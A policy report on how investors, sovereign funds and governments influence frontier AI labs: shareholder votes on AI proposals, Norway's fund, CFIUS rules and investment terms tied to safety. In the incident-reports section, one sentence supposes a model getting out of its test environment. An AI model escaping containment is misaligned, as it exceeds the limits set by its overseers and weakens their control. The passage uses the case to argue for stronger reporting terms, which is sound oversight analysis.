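Investors can also react to a lab's conduct when it asks for more money. Early in 2026 xAI faced a scandal over sexualised images that people had made with its chatbot, Grok. The Qatar Investment Authority and MGX invested in the company again that January. They may have agreed the terms before the scandal grew, so their investment is weak evidence of what they thought of it.

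OpenAI's struggle to raise money in the autumn gave investors a better chance to win concessions, but the only ones that became known were a lower price and a possible arrangement on computing capacity. Investors may also have asked about testing, since anyone who put in several hundred million dollars would have questioned OpenAI's managers in private. But outsiders would find it hard to check an unpublished promise about testing, and later managers could easily drop it.

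### Shareholder votes on AI

Listed companies leave better evidence, because they must publish the results of shareholder votes and some funds also publish how they voted. In the United States, shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, mostly to ask the board for a report or a change of policy. The board can usually ignore a proposal even if it passes.

Alphabet is the most useful case because it owns Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to build the most capable models. Its shareholders voted on ten such proposals on 5 June 2026. The board opposed them all, and none passed. The table shows those that concerned AI, data or voting rights. The vote shares come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The last column comes from the voting record of Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs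 Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

| Proposal | Who filed it | Votes in favour | Estimate without Class B shares | Norway's fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | NorthStar; Mercy Investment | 31.1% | 95.9% | for |
| Report on data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% | 37.6% | against |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 28.6% | for |
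| Report on climate goals, given AI's demand for power | Trillium | 7.3% | 22.6% | against |
| Report on handling of customers' data | Zevin Asset Management | 6.0% | 18.5% | for |
| AI oversight written into the audit committee's duties | SHARE, for the Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada | 3.7% | 11.5% | against |
| Report on AI and water use | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 4.6% | against |

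Alphabet's Class B shares, most of which belong to the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, carry ten votes each. They make up 6.9% of the company's shares but have 58.9% of the votes. Investors cast about 12.4 billion votes on each proposal. If Class B holders cast all 8.4 billion of their votes, everyone else cast only 4 billion, so a proposal that Class B holders opposed would have received only 32% even if every other voter had backed it.

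The estimates in the table are upper limits because they assume that every Class B vote went against the proposal. Outside support was lower if some Class B holders did not vote or voted in favour. The misinformation proposal got 1.146 billion votes, which is 9.3% of all votes cast but 28.6% of the 4 billion cast by outside shareholders. Even at these upper limits, only the proposal on equal votes could have won a majority of outside votes. A majority of outside shareholders rejected each AI proposal, so the founders were not solely responsible for the defeats.

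None of the ten proposals asked Alphabet to test models more thoroughly before release, let in independent evaluators or slow down. The closest was the Canadian church pension plan's request to make the board's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI. Alphabet answered that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which met once that year. Alphabet may have created the committee in response to investors' concerns, but it did so months before the vote, and nobody has shown that the pension plan's request prompted it. American rules let a company leave out a repeated proposal that won less than 5% of the vote the first time, so Alphabet can probably keep this one off next year's agenda.

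The proposal on customers' data had the most organised campaign. More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, wanted Alphabet to report on how governments might use its cloud and AI services for surveillance, censorship or choosing targets. After the company opposed the proposal, they asked to meet management, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026). Marcela Pinilla, who runs sustainable investing at Zevin, said they wanted to know whether Google could see how a government used its tools and would step in if it found misuse.

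The coalition managed $1.15 trillion but owned only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet, or 0.05% of the company ($2.2 billion ÷ $4.4 trillion). Norway's fund then announced that it would vote for the proposal, which brought the campaign far more attention, but the proposal still got only 6% of the vote. A fund with 1% of Alphabet's Class A shares has about 58 million votes, less than half a percent of those cast, so even the world's largest sovereign fund needs many other shareholders to vote with it.

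At Meta, the founder's extra votes have a similar effect, giving the founder 60.8% of the total. In 2026, a proposal for a report on the data used to train AI received 10.2% of the vote. If all the founder's votes went against it, at least a quarter of the other votes were in favour (10.2 ÷ 39.2). Railpen, which manages pensions for British railway workers, said in advance that it would support a proposal for Meta to publish results separately for each class of share (Railpen (2026)). This would let outsiders see how ordinary shareholders voted without having to estimate it.

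Amazon is a useful comparison with Alphabet and Meta because it has no founder with extra votes. A proposal there for a report on how data centres and AI would affect the company's climate targets got 18.4% support, the most for any AI-related proposal at the three companies in 2026. Similar proposals got about 7% at each of the other two. But a proposal for a council of workers to advise Amazon on AI got 0.001%, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises institutional investors on how to vote.

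Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Support for resubmitted proposals was steadier. Between 2025 and 2026, support for the proposal on training data went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. Much of the latest fall in the average therefore came from new proposals that got little support, so it is weak evidence that investors are losing interest in AI.

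Other changes do make it harder to press a company this way. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest American fund managers, have pulled back from environmental and social campaigns amid a political backlash, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026). The American securities regulator has also stopped reviewing companies' requests to leave shareholder proposals off the agenda. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote.

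Anthropic's shareholders can use the same method now that the company is listed. The founders have about 61% of the general vote, leaving about 39% for other shareholders. If those shareholders backed a proposal for safety audits as strongly as Alphabet's seem to have backed the misinformation report, it would get about 11% of the vote (28.6% × 39%). That would be enough to bring the proposal back the next year and might embarrass the board, but it would be far from passing.

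### How Norway's fund votes on AI

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, managed by Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), holds about $2.3 trillion and owns around 1% of the largest technology companies. NBIM explains most of its votes against management and many of its votes against shareholder proposals, and these explanations amount to a working policy. It will consider supporting a proposal that asks for information if the company discloses less than a financial investor needs. It votes against a proposal if it sees no significant gap in how the company manages the risk, or if the proposal dictates strategy or detailed methods.

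NBIM has applied these rules to AI fairly consistently. At Microsoft's meeting in December 2024, it supported a report on AI-generated misinformation and opposed one on the sources of AI training data (NBIM). It voted the same way on both subjects at Alphabet in 2026. Its policy therefore favours publishing more about AI's effects on society. But at Alphabet it sided with management on the question closest to safety, which was who on the board is responsible for AI. It opposed the proposal on the audit committee's duties because it found no significant gap in the company's oversight.

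Norway's wealth fund voted to re-elect all ten of Alphabet's directors, though it does oppose directors for reasons other than AI risk. It voted against Satya Nadella at Microsoft in 2024 because he is both chairman and chief executive. At Meta in 2026, it withheld its vote from John Elkann because it doubted he had enough time for the job, and it supported five of the ten shareholder proposals, including one on data privacy and AI, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment*. Voting against a director over how a company handles AI risk would put more pressure on the board than asking for a report, because directors care about their own election results.

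NBIM's votes on human rights have varied more. In late 2025 it voted against a proposal that Microsoft assess its human rights checks, after reports that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's products for mass surveillance. It held 1.35% of Microsoft, worth about $50 billion (Skjeseth 2025, *Norway*). In June 2026 it supported every shareholder proposal at the software company Palantir, including one on human rights checks. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* linked the decision to pressure from the Norwegian public.

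In May the Norwegian broadcaster NRK published an analysis of the fund's votes at about 850 technology companies since 2013. The fund had supported 89.8% of management proposals and opposed 54.6% of shareholder proposals. It had voted more than 400 times against proposals on climate, privacy and children's safety online, according to MojaNorwegia's *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (2026), a Polish-language report.

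Carine Smith Ihenacho, who is responsible for the fund's voting, replied that boards know their companies best and that shareholder proposals are sometimes too detailed or serve the interests of particular groups. The fund prefers to influence companies by talking to them. *Å ikke velge er også et valg*, a critical commentary in the Norwegian technology publication Digi.no, argues that talks and votes belong together, because a vote shows a company how seriously to take what the shareholder said in private. The fund can get a private hearing more easily than most investors, but outsiders cannot check what it asked for or whether anything changed.

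The fund has very little say at SpaceX, the owner of xAI, which listed in June. On 30 June it owned 0.05% of SpaceX but had only 0.01% of the votes, according to Universal Asset Owners (2026), a site for large investors. Musk had 82.4% of the votes after the share sale, compared with 85.1% in the earlier filing. At Nvidia, by contrast, the fund owns 1.28% of the shares and has 1.28% of the votes. Selling its SpaceX shares would not protect the fund from the damage a badly run lab could do, because it also owns shares in nearly every other large company.

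### The direction of the pressure

Investors with large stakes in one lab have mostly pressed it to protect its revenue and keep its staff, rather than to move faster. Nobody is known to have told Anthropic to release a model sooner, and OpenAI's investors in 2023 wanted the company to survive. But in both crises, investors wanted the people who said they were acting for safety, OpenAI's directors and Amodei, to change course or soften their approach. Later boards also learned from Altman's return that they could lose the company if they dismissed a chief executive on such grounds.

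Pressure toward caution has come from investors who own small parts of many companies, as Alex Friedman's argument about diversified funds would predict. Most of it came from church pension plans, ethical fund managers and, on some questions, Norway's fund. They asked for disclosure and got little support. Friedman's argument also implies that the biggest diversified funds should care most, yet the Norwegian fund and most of Alphabet's other outside shareholders opposed the proposal on board oversight. One reason may be that a fund manager has to defend each vote as good for that company's shareholders, which is hard to do when the benefit is avoiding a disaster elsewhere.

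Dramatic cases are better documented than routine ones. Much of what is known about November 2023 comes from testimony and messages that emerged because Musk sued. Without that case, Toner might never have explained under oath why the board gave way. If GIC asked Anthropic about its safety tests in an ordinary meeting, or SoftBank asked OpenAI to hurry, there would be no such record.

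## Whether investors are free to act for their governments

If Singapore's government asked GIC to get early warning of dangerous models from Anthropic, GIC would have to decide whether its mandate allowed the request. Anthropic's lawyers would have to check whether agreeing would involve CFIUS, the American committee that screens foreign investment. Most large public funds could make such a request only to protect their investment. CFIUS's rules cover most of the rights that a government worried about safety would want, although investors from four countries are largely exempt.

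### What the funds' own mandates allow

| Fund | Who chooses the board | Purpose | Can a minister direct an investment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPP Investments (Canada) | federal cabinet, after the finance minister consults the provinces | maximum return without undue risk | no |
| Ontario Teachers' (Canada) | the province and the teachers' federation, five members each, plus a chair they choose together | paying members' pensions | no |
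| GPIF (Japan) | health and labour minister | safe and efficient investment for pension members | no, but the minister sets a return target |
| GIC (Singapore) | the government, with the president's agreement | long-term growth of the reserves above inflation | the government says it does not |
| Norway's fund | the cabinet, which appoints the central bank's board | highest possible return at acceptable risk | no, but the finance ministry writes the mandate |
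| Qatar Investment Authority | the emir | growth of the national wealth | no published rule prevents it |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | its state-linked owners | returns from AI and related technology | no published rule prevents it |

Canada has gone furthest to keep ministers out of investment decisions. CPP Investments, which manages the reserves of the national pension plan, must by law seek "a maximum rate of return, without undue risk of loss". The cabinet can issue directives to most state-owned companies but not to this one, and changing its law requires the consent of two-thirds of the provinces with two-thirds of the population. When the federal government wanted pension funds to invest more at home in 2024, it asked Stephen Poloz, a former governor of the Bank of Canada, to look for ways to encourage them. Quebec, by contrast, has given its public pension manager, the Caisse de dépôt, a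 second purpose by law, which is to contribute to the province's economic development as well as earn returns.

Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund (GPIF), one of the largest pension funds in the world, could do even less at a lab than the Canadian funds could. It is not allowed to pick shares itself, so outside managers buy them and cast the votes. It will own Anthropic shares only if those managers buy them, for example because Anthropic has joined an index they track. The law also requires GPIF to invest solely for the benefit of pension members, and Japanese officials take this to mean that the reserves can't be used to serve other policies.

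Singapore's arrangement is less clear-cut. GIC manages the reserves for the government, which says it does not interfere in individual investments. But serving ministers have long sat on GIC's board, and Lee Hsien Loong became its chairman while he was prime minister. The fund can therefore learn what the cabinet wants without being sent instructions. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has ever affected GIC's conversations with Anthropic.

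Norwegian politicians control their fund through published rules. In November 2025 parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions, its practice of selling shares in companies over their conduct, while a commission reviewed the guidelines. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies. Politicians therefore intervened openly in a matter that affected the fund's AI holdings, and the effect was that the fund kept the shares.

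A Gulf ruler can act with fewer formalities. The emir appoints the Qatari fund's board, and MGX's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so any request MGX made to a lab would be hard to distinguish from the state's wishes. No pension law would prevent Abu Dhabi from using its stakes to promote safety, but its known requests so far have concerned computing capacity.

### The promise to invest on economic grounds

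In 2008, when Western governments feared that state investors would buy companies for political reasons, a group of countries including Norway, Singapore, Qatar and the UAE agreed 24 voluntary rules for sovereign wealth funds, known as the Santiago Principles. Under Principle 19, a fund should seek the best financial return for the risk it takes and decide on "economic and financial grounds". If other considerations affect its decisions, it should set them out in its investment policy and publish them. Principle 21 allows funds to use their shareholder rights if they follow that policy and protect the value of their investments.

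A fund could therefore press a lab on safety under the Principles by arguing that an accident would damage its holdings, or by adding AI safety to its published policy, much as Norway added ethical criteria. A minister's private instruction to obtain information about a new model would breach the Principles. They carry no penalties, but host governments would be more suspicious of the next purchase by a fund that was caught.

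The Principles do not cover money managed for individual pension members, so they do not apply to the Canadian and Japanese pension funds. The laws governing those funds are stricter anyway.

### Tokyo's hold over SoftBank

SoftBank has no public mandate. Masayoshi Son is its largest shareholder, and the government appoints none of its directors. The Bank of Japan owns some SoftBank shares through exchange-traded funds that it bought to support the stock market, but the fund managers vote those shares. Japan's foreign exchange law requires companies to give the government advance notice of foreign investments in only a few sectors, such as weapons and narcotics, so SoftBank did not need the government's permission to buy its stake in OpenAI.

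The government has more power over SoftBank's business at home. The state allocates the radio spectrum that SoftBank's telecoms subsidiary uses, and in 2024 the economy ministry granted the subsidiary up to ¥42.1 billion for AI computing. Ministers have used such power before. Yoshihide Suga campaigned for lower mobile charges, first as chief cabinet secretary and then as prime minister, and in 2021 SoftBank and its rivals introduced much cheaper plans.

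Suga was asking SoftBank to change prices that it set itself. A minister who wanted OpenAI to delay a model could ask Son to raise the matter, and Son would have good reason to help. But SoftBank has no director at OpenAI, so at most he could pass on the request and speak in its favour.

### When CFIUS may review a small stake

CFIUS has existed since 1975. Congress gave it a statutory basis in 2007, after a controversy over a UAE company and American ports, and extended its powers to some minority stakes in 2018 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

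CFIUS may review a small foreign stake, such as a Singaporean fund's 2% of a frontier lab, only if the company deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A lab with a popular chatbot probably qualifies, because it is likely to hold health or financial details about more than a million people, the usual threshold for personal data. It is less clear whether the lab's models are critical technologies, since that depends largely on export controls. The Biden administration placed controls on the most advanced closed models in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind them.

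CFIUS would then look at how much power the fund had, because it may review any foreign purchase that gives the buyer control of an American business. eCFR's *Control*, a page of the US government's online code of regulations, defines control to include the power of a dominant minority shareholder, whether or not the shareholder uses it. A stake of up to 10% of the votes falls outside this review if the investor holds it solely for passive investment. An example in the regulations, reprinted by CustomsMobile, shows that an investor fails that test if it also negotiates the right to appoint a director. SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, which is above the 10% limit, so it can avoid this review only if its stake does not give it control.

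The Singaporean fund's 2% would not give it control. CFIUS could review the purchase only if the fund also received one of the rights set out in FindLaw's *Covered investment*:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a board seat, a board observer or the right to nominate a director;
- involvement in substantive decisions about the company's critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, other than by voting its shares.

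Because voting is exempt, a fund can support a shareholder proposal on safety audits without exposing itself to review. Ordinary financial accounts do not count as technical information. A veto over model releases would be open to review if the models were critical technologies.

Safety test results are harder to classify. The rule covers information needed to design, develop or test a lab's technology. A detailed testing method could fall under that definition, while a short statement that a model had failed a test on biological weapons might not. A government could perhaps receive only the statement, which may be all it needs. A cautious lab would probably want CFIUS's view before sending either the method or the statement.

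Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. Under eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the parties must file at least 30 days before closing if the investor gets one of the listed rights in a company whose critical technology would need an export licence to reach the investor's country. They must also file when a state-backed investor buys a substantial interest, which eCFR's *Substantial interest* sets at 25% of the votes, far above any foreign fund's known stake in a lab. But CFIUS can review a smaller purchase even when the parties don't have to report it, as in an official eCFR example where a foreign company buys 4% of a technology maker and gets the right to send an observer to its board.

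A fund cannot avoid the rules by buying a passive stake and asking for more rights later, because a change in an existing shareholder's rights can require a filing. LexBlog, a site for lawyers' commentary, describes CFIUS guidance that made such two-stage investments riskier. A foreign backer may avoid the rules by investing through an American venture fund if it gets none of the listed rights, as another official example in eCFR shows.

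Once the parties file, the delay depends on the form they use. CFIUS told Congress in its report on 2025 that a declaration, the short form, gets a response within 30 days. A full notice allows 45 days for review, 45 for investigation, 15 more in extraordinary circumstances and 15 for the president to decide, for a total of up to 120 days. CFIUS can also examine a completed deal that nobody reported.

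### Which countries are partly exempt

CFIUS's excepted states are Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Investors from these countries must meet several tests to qualify for the exception, including one on ownership. Qualifying owners must hold at least 80% of an investor that is not listed on a stock exchange in the United States or an excepted state, but only a majority of one that is, according to CustomsMobile's *Minimum excepted ownership*. An investor that qualifies can take a board observer seat at a lab or receive its technical information without giving CFIUS the power to review the deal, as long as it does not gain control.

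Ontario Teachers' and CPP Investments probably qualify. GIC, SoftBank, the Norwegian fund and the Gulf funds do not, because their countries are not on the list.

The Trump administration has promised faster reviews for allies, but by the summer of 2026 it had not changed the basic rules. CFIUS was still piloting its Known Investor Program, in which frequent filers answer detailed questions in advance. The program does not change which deals CFIUS may review. Its participants' names are confidential, according to CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Japanese or Singaporean fund is among them.

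American law also recognises that a state-owned investor can be independent of its government. CFIUS may waive the compulsory filing for an investor with a substantial government owner if the government does not direct its investments and the investor has cooperated in the past. CFIUS granted no such waivers in 2025. A fund that lobbied a lab at its minister's request would find it harder to get a waiver.

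### Whether the rules keep foreign money passive

A small investor can face review for holding much the same rights a middle power would want: technical information, a place in the boardroom and a say over releases. American policy also favours investors who do without these rights. In its America First Investment Policy, the White House (2025) welcomed passive stakes from all foreign investors, meaning shares with no vote, board rights, managerial influence or private access to technology. The law firm Morgan Lewis concluded in *President Issues National Security Memorandum on America First Investment Policy* (2025) that this language closely followed existing regulations and did not appear to change policy on passive investment.

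The best-known cases concern AI chips. In 2024 CFIUS was reviewing a plan by the Abu Dhabi company G42 to buy shares in Cerebras, an American chipmaker. The companies changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it. American officials had also reportedly made a venture fund backed by Saudi Aramco sell its stake in Rain, a chip start-up in which Sam Altman had invested.

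No CFIUS order or condition on a foreign fund's stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because CFIUS must keep even the existence of a filing confidential. The closest public case is the 2024 sale of non-voting Anthropic shares by FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. A company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, agreed to buy about $500 million of them. Anthropic, not CFIUS, turned down Saudi buyers.

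The labs' bargaining power and the funds' own priorities probably limit foreign funds' rights more than American law does. If CFIUS were the main constraint, exempt Canadian and British investors should have obtained more rights than Singaporean ones. But Ontario Teachers' and the British asset manager Baillie Gifford have both invested in Anthropic, and neither has announced a director or observer there. Most of Anthropic's American venture investors have no known seat either. Private contracts could, however, contain rights that nobody has announced.

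CFIUS also clears many of the deals it reviews. In 2025 it cleared 92 of the 140 declarations it assessed without asking for more, and it adopted security agreements or orders for only 17 of 207 full notices, including two deals that the parties abandoned. Japanese investors filed 18 declarations, the most of any country, and Singaporean investors filed 13. These figures cover every industry, and investors who expected trouble may have dropped their plans or given up rights before filing. Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) found no significant link in the 2025 data between the new policy and case outcomes.

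The delay of a CFIUS review may discourage investors from seeking access more than the risk of refusal does. Anthropic has been able to choose among investors, and a fund whose request for a board observer would require a four-month review is less attractive than one that makes no such request. A lab that doesn't want to share technical information can also cite CFIUS as a polite reason to say no.

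American rules would probably let Ontario Teachers' receive safety information from a lab, but no Canadian minister can order the pension fund to ask for it. In the UAE, Abu Dhabi's rulers can decide what MGX asks for, but American officials would have the most reason to examine what a lab tells it.

### Japan's $550 billion

Japan's government has also committed money directly. In July 2025 it agreed to provide $550 billion in investments and loans to the United States in return for a 15% tariff on most Japanese goods, instead of the 25% Trump had threatened. The two governments set out the terms that September in their *Memorandum of Understanding with Respect to Strategic Investments*. It covers chips, energy, AI and several other sectors, and calls for the investments to be made by 19 January 2029.

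A committee chaired by the US commerce secretary recommends projects, and the president selects them. The committee has only American members, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama, but it consults a second committee of American and Japanese officials before recommending a project. Japan then has at least 45 working days to provide the money in dollars. The United States creates a separate company for each project, which it or its nominees run. On paper, Japan has about as little control over these companies as a passive fund has over a lab.

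Japan supplies the money, but the two governments share the income equally until each has received a set amount. That amount is the annual interest plus an instalment of the original investment, which is spread over the project's life or 20 years, whichever is shorter. After that, the United States gets 90% and Japan 10%.

On a hypothetical $1 billion project with a life of at least 20 years and an interest rate of 5%, the set amount in the first year is $100 million, made up of $50 million in interest and $50 million of the investment.

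| Income in the first year | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| $150m | $75m | $75m |
| $200m | $100m | $100m |
| $300m | $110m | $190m |
| $300m, after Japan has refused to fund a project | $70m | $230m |

The project has to earn $200 million before Japan receives its full $100 million, although any shortfall carries over. If Japan refuses to fund a project, it loses the interest part of its set amount until the United States has gained as much as Japan withheld, and the president may also raise tariffs. The memorandum is not legally binding, and either side can end it by written notice, but the tariff threat gives Japan a strong reason to keep paying.

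Power for AI was among the first uses of the money. Candidates for the opening round included gas-fired generation for data centres, Bernama reported early in 2026. The clearest link to a frontier lab is the gas-fired generation for OpenAI's site in Ohio. Tokyo's public money thus supports a SoftBank project for an American lab, and the American president selected the power plants. *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026) reported that Japan's trade minister said in September that AI and chips would weigh heavily in the next round. In October Japan also agreed to invest up to $21 billion in two New York chip factories for GlobalFoundries, which is majority-owned by Mubadala, according to The Straits Times' *As Japan pursues a chip-industry reboot, it’s being pressed to build America’s*.

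Lenders have committed money more slowly than the two governments have announced projects. By July the governments had announced projects worth more than $100 billion, but the first batch had only about $2.2 billion in financing commitments, according to a Reuters report carried in Chinese by 金融界's *美日传大消息！路透：摩根大通等银行拟助力日本5500亿美元对美投资融资* (2026). The state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation provided about a third, and MUFG, SMBC's parent group and Mizuho provided the rest. The banks had told the government that long-term dollars were expensive for them even with state guarantees.

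American banks have since helped. In November Citi expanded a group of loans for gas-fired power in Pennsylvania and Texas to $8.58 billion, and a Japanese state insurer insured the commercial lenders' share, according to Trend's *Citi expands syndicated financing for US gas-fired power projects to $8.58B*. The two sums total about 2% of the $550 billion, though other loans may have followed.

### What a government can buy that a fund cannot

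William Chou of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, considers the memorandum a powerful framework for advancing both countries' industrial and security interests. There is a good argument that the memorandum gives Japan more than shares in a lab would.

A government can trade investment for things that no lab can sell, such as lower tariffs. Ryosei Akazawa, the minister who negotiated Japan's deal with the US, says it cut the expected annual cost of US tariffs by more than ¥2 trillion, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Keep Investment, Loan Commitment to U.S*. At 160 yen to the dollar, that is $12.5 billion a year, or about $42 billion by January 2029. By his estimate, Japan would come out ahead even if it invested all $550 billion and lost 7% of it. But Akazawa is judging his own deal, and much of the benefit goes to exporters while public institutions carry much of the risk.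 Still, GIC's stake in Anthropic could not have lowered a tariff, and Saudi Arabia got access to advanced chips after its pledge to Washington.

Governments also have more freedom in what they ask for. A minister can offer money for a power station and ask in return for joint testing of dangerous models, without having to show that the request will increase pension savers' returns. Japan has an official channel for such a request, because the joint committee may consider each country's strategic interests before the Americans recommend a project. Washington can order what an investor could only request, since it has authority over the labs and over exports.

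Most of the money is still unspent, which gives Japan some leverage. After Democrats won control of Congress in November, the Japanese government said it would honour the pledge, and according to Jiji Press it wants to use the money as a bargaining chip against unexpected moves by Trump. If the US government wants AI and chip projects funded soon, Japan can ask for something in return for agreeing quickly. This resembles the soft power that Dario Amodei expected from investors who might join later rounds, except that the US government, unlike a lab, can punish Japan for holding back.

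So far, the investment has mostly protected Japan from harm that Washington itself had threatened. An unnamed Japanese government source told The Straits Times that it was "essentially about buying time". Nori Chiou of the investment firm White Oak Capital said Japan was paying for American chip capacity without necessarily gaining the technology it wanted. Japanese companies benefit, since the Americans should choose Japanese suppliers over other foreign ones where feasible, and The Straits Times expects equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron to gain from the chip factories. But the memorandum has no terms on AI safety, and Japan is not known to have asked for any.

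A much smaller deal may come closer to what a middle power needs. Japan became the first international partner in the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to use AI in scientific research, through a $1 billion partnership announced in the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Japan's science and economy ministries are parties to it, so it involves officials and researchers who could use what they learn. The partnership gives the ministries no say over OpenAI or Anthropic, but buying $1 billion of shares in either company wouldn't either.

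## Terms that could tie investment to safety

No published terms of an investment in a frontier lab depend on how the lab tests or releases its models. American law would allow such a condition, and people who favor attaching conditions to investment want funds to ask for one. Five kinds of term could, in principle, tie investment to safety.

| Term | Who has to agree | How the lab could avoid it | After a listing |
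|---|---|---|---|
| An instalment that depends on access for outside evaluators | the lab and the investor | find the money elsewhere, or get a waiver | lasts until the final payment |
| A right to incident reports | the lab's managers, and perhaps CFIUS | define "incident" narrowly | can last, with limits on the fund's trading |
| An observer on a safety committee | the board that runs the committee, and perhaps CFIUS | settle matters before the committee meets | usually ends |
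| An interest rate tied to an audit | the borrower and its lenders | repay early, or pick a lenient auditor | unaffected |
| Funds that vote or invest together | each fund's trustees | sell shares to other investors | lasts, but the lab has many more buyers |

### Conditions that a lab has accepted

Anthropic already takes money on terms that depend on its progress. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an April agreement in which Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each available when Anthropic reaches a milestone in computing capacity. Google offered up to $20 billion, which Anthropic could request until December 2030 if it met conditions in its computing contracts and reached revenue targets. AMD (2026) announced a commitment to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, alongside a plan for Anthropic to deploy up to two gigawatts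 of AMD's chips.

Such terms can remain in force after a company goes public. Zinner reported that $10 billion of Google's offer remained after Anthropic's listing. Amazon's financing also continues under the April agreement, and Amazon receives shares when Anthropic draws on that financing.

But all these conditions reward growth. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded Google's revenue targets, so Google was asking for something Anthropic meant to do anyway. A safety condition would sometimes require a lab to do something it would rather not do.

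Suppliers also have more to offer than a fund does. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic warned investors that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It still signed their terms. A pension fund seeking its own condition could not threaten to withhold chips or customers.

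### Instalments that depend on evaluators

A contract of this kind would have to name the evaluators, or say how to choose them, and list what they may examine and for how long. Payment should depend on access rather than test results, because a lab that lost money whenever a model failed would have a reason to prefer easy tests. The condition might add little burden for Anthropic, since Mowshowitz takes its prospectus to mean that it will accept embedded evaluators anyway. The contract would then mainly give Anthropic a financial reason to keep that promise.

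In a hypothetical deal, an investor promises a lab $30 billion in three instalments of $10 billion, and will pay the last one only if evaluators have examined each major model before release. Every dollar the lab raises adds $1.30 to its value, because it buys computing power that the lab can use profitably. The new investor gets shares worth $1, and the other 30 cents goes to the existing owners. If the lab refuses to give evaluators access, it loses the last instalment and looks for the money elsewhere.

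| Share that other investors replace | Money still missing | Cost of refusing | Accept if access costs $0.1bn? | Accept if access costs $1bn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5bn | $1.5bn | yes | yes |
| 80% | $2bn | $0.6bn | yes | no |
| 100% | none | none | no | no |

If giving evaluators access costs the lab $100 million, mostly for staff time and secure offices, it should refuse the investor's terms only when others would replace more than about 97% of the money. If the evaluators' work also delays a release, bringing the total cost to $1 billion, the lab should refuse when others would replace more than two-thirds.

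The bottom row assumes that the new investors pay the same share price. OpenAI's price cut this autumn cost its existing shareholders about $2.1 billion on a $20 billion round. A similar cut on $10 billion would cost about $1 billion, so a lab could replace all the money and still be worse off than if it had let the evaluators in. Other investors might also wonder why the lab gave up $10 billion to keep evaluators out, and offer less.

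The lab could also comply in form only, by giving evaluators just a few days with an early version of a model. The contract would need to set a minimum evaluation period and require the lab to give evaluators the version it intends to release.

The investor loses its bargaining power once it has made the last payment. SoftBank's 2026 agreement allowed earlier payment if OpenAI listed, and a similar clause here could release the money before the evaluators had seen anything. To keep some bargaining power, the investor could ask for a warrant that gave it extra shares if the lab later ended the evaluators' access. A warrant can remain in force after a listing, though the extra shares would dilute the lab's other shareholders.

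### Incident reports

A right to incident reports would be less work for a lab, because it already has to write some of them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and keeps those reports out of the public record. A fund could ask for a copy at the same time. Managers could agree to this right in a side letter without changing the company's charter, although a foreign fund might need CFIUS's view on any technical detail.

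The easiest way for a lab to avoid reporting an incident is to define the term narrowly. If a model gets out of its test environment during a badly configured test, the lab might classify that as a fault in the test. A fund would do better with a list of events the lab must report, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or any unauthorised access to an outside computer system. It would also want the right to have an independent reviewer check the log.

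After a listing, a fund that received secret reports could not trade the shares until the information became public, which many funds would find inconvenient. Listing also replaces some private reports with public ones. American listed companies must disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. According to a Hindustan Times headline, Anthropic disclosed in its listing documents security failures involving four of its models and a month-long pause in training. Every investor could read about these, but probably too late to influence what the company did.

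### An observer on a safety committee

The best precedent for a seat is ASML's at the French lab Mistral AI. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips, led a Mistral funding round with €1.3 billion (ASML, 2025). In return, ASML received a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee and "an advisory role" in strategy and technology decisions, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ASML Mistral AI enter strategic partnership*. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, took the seat.

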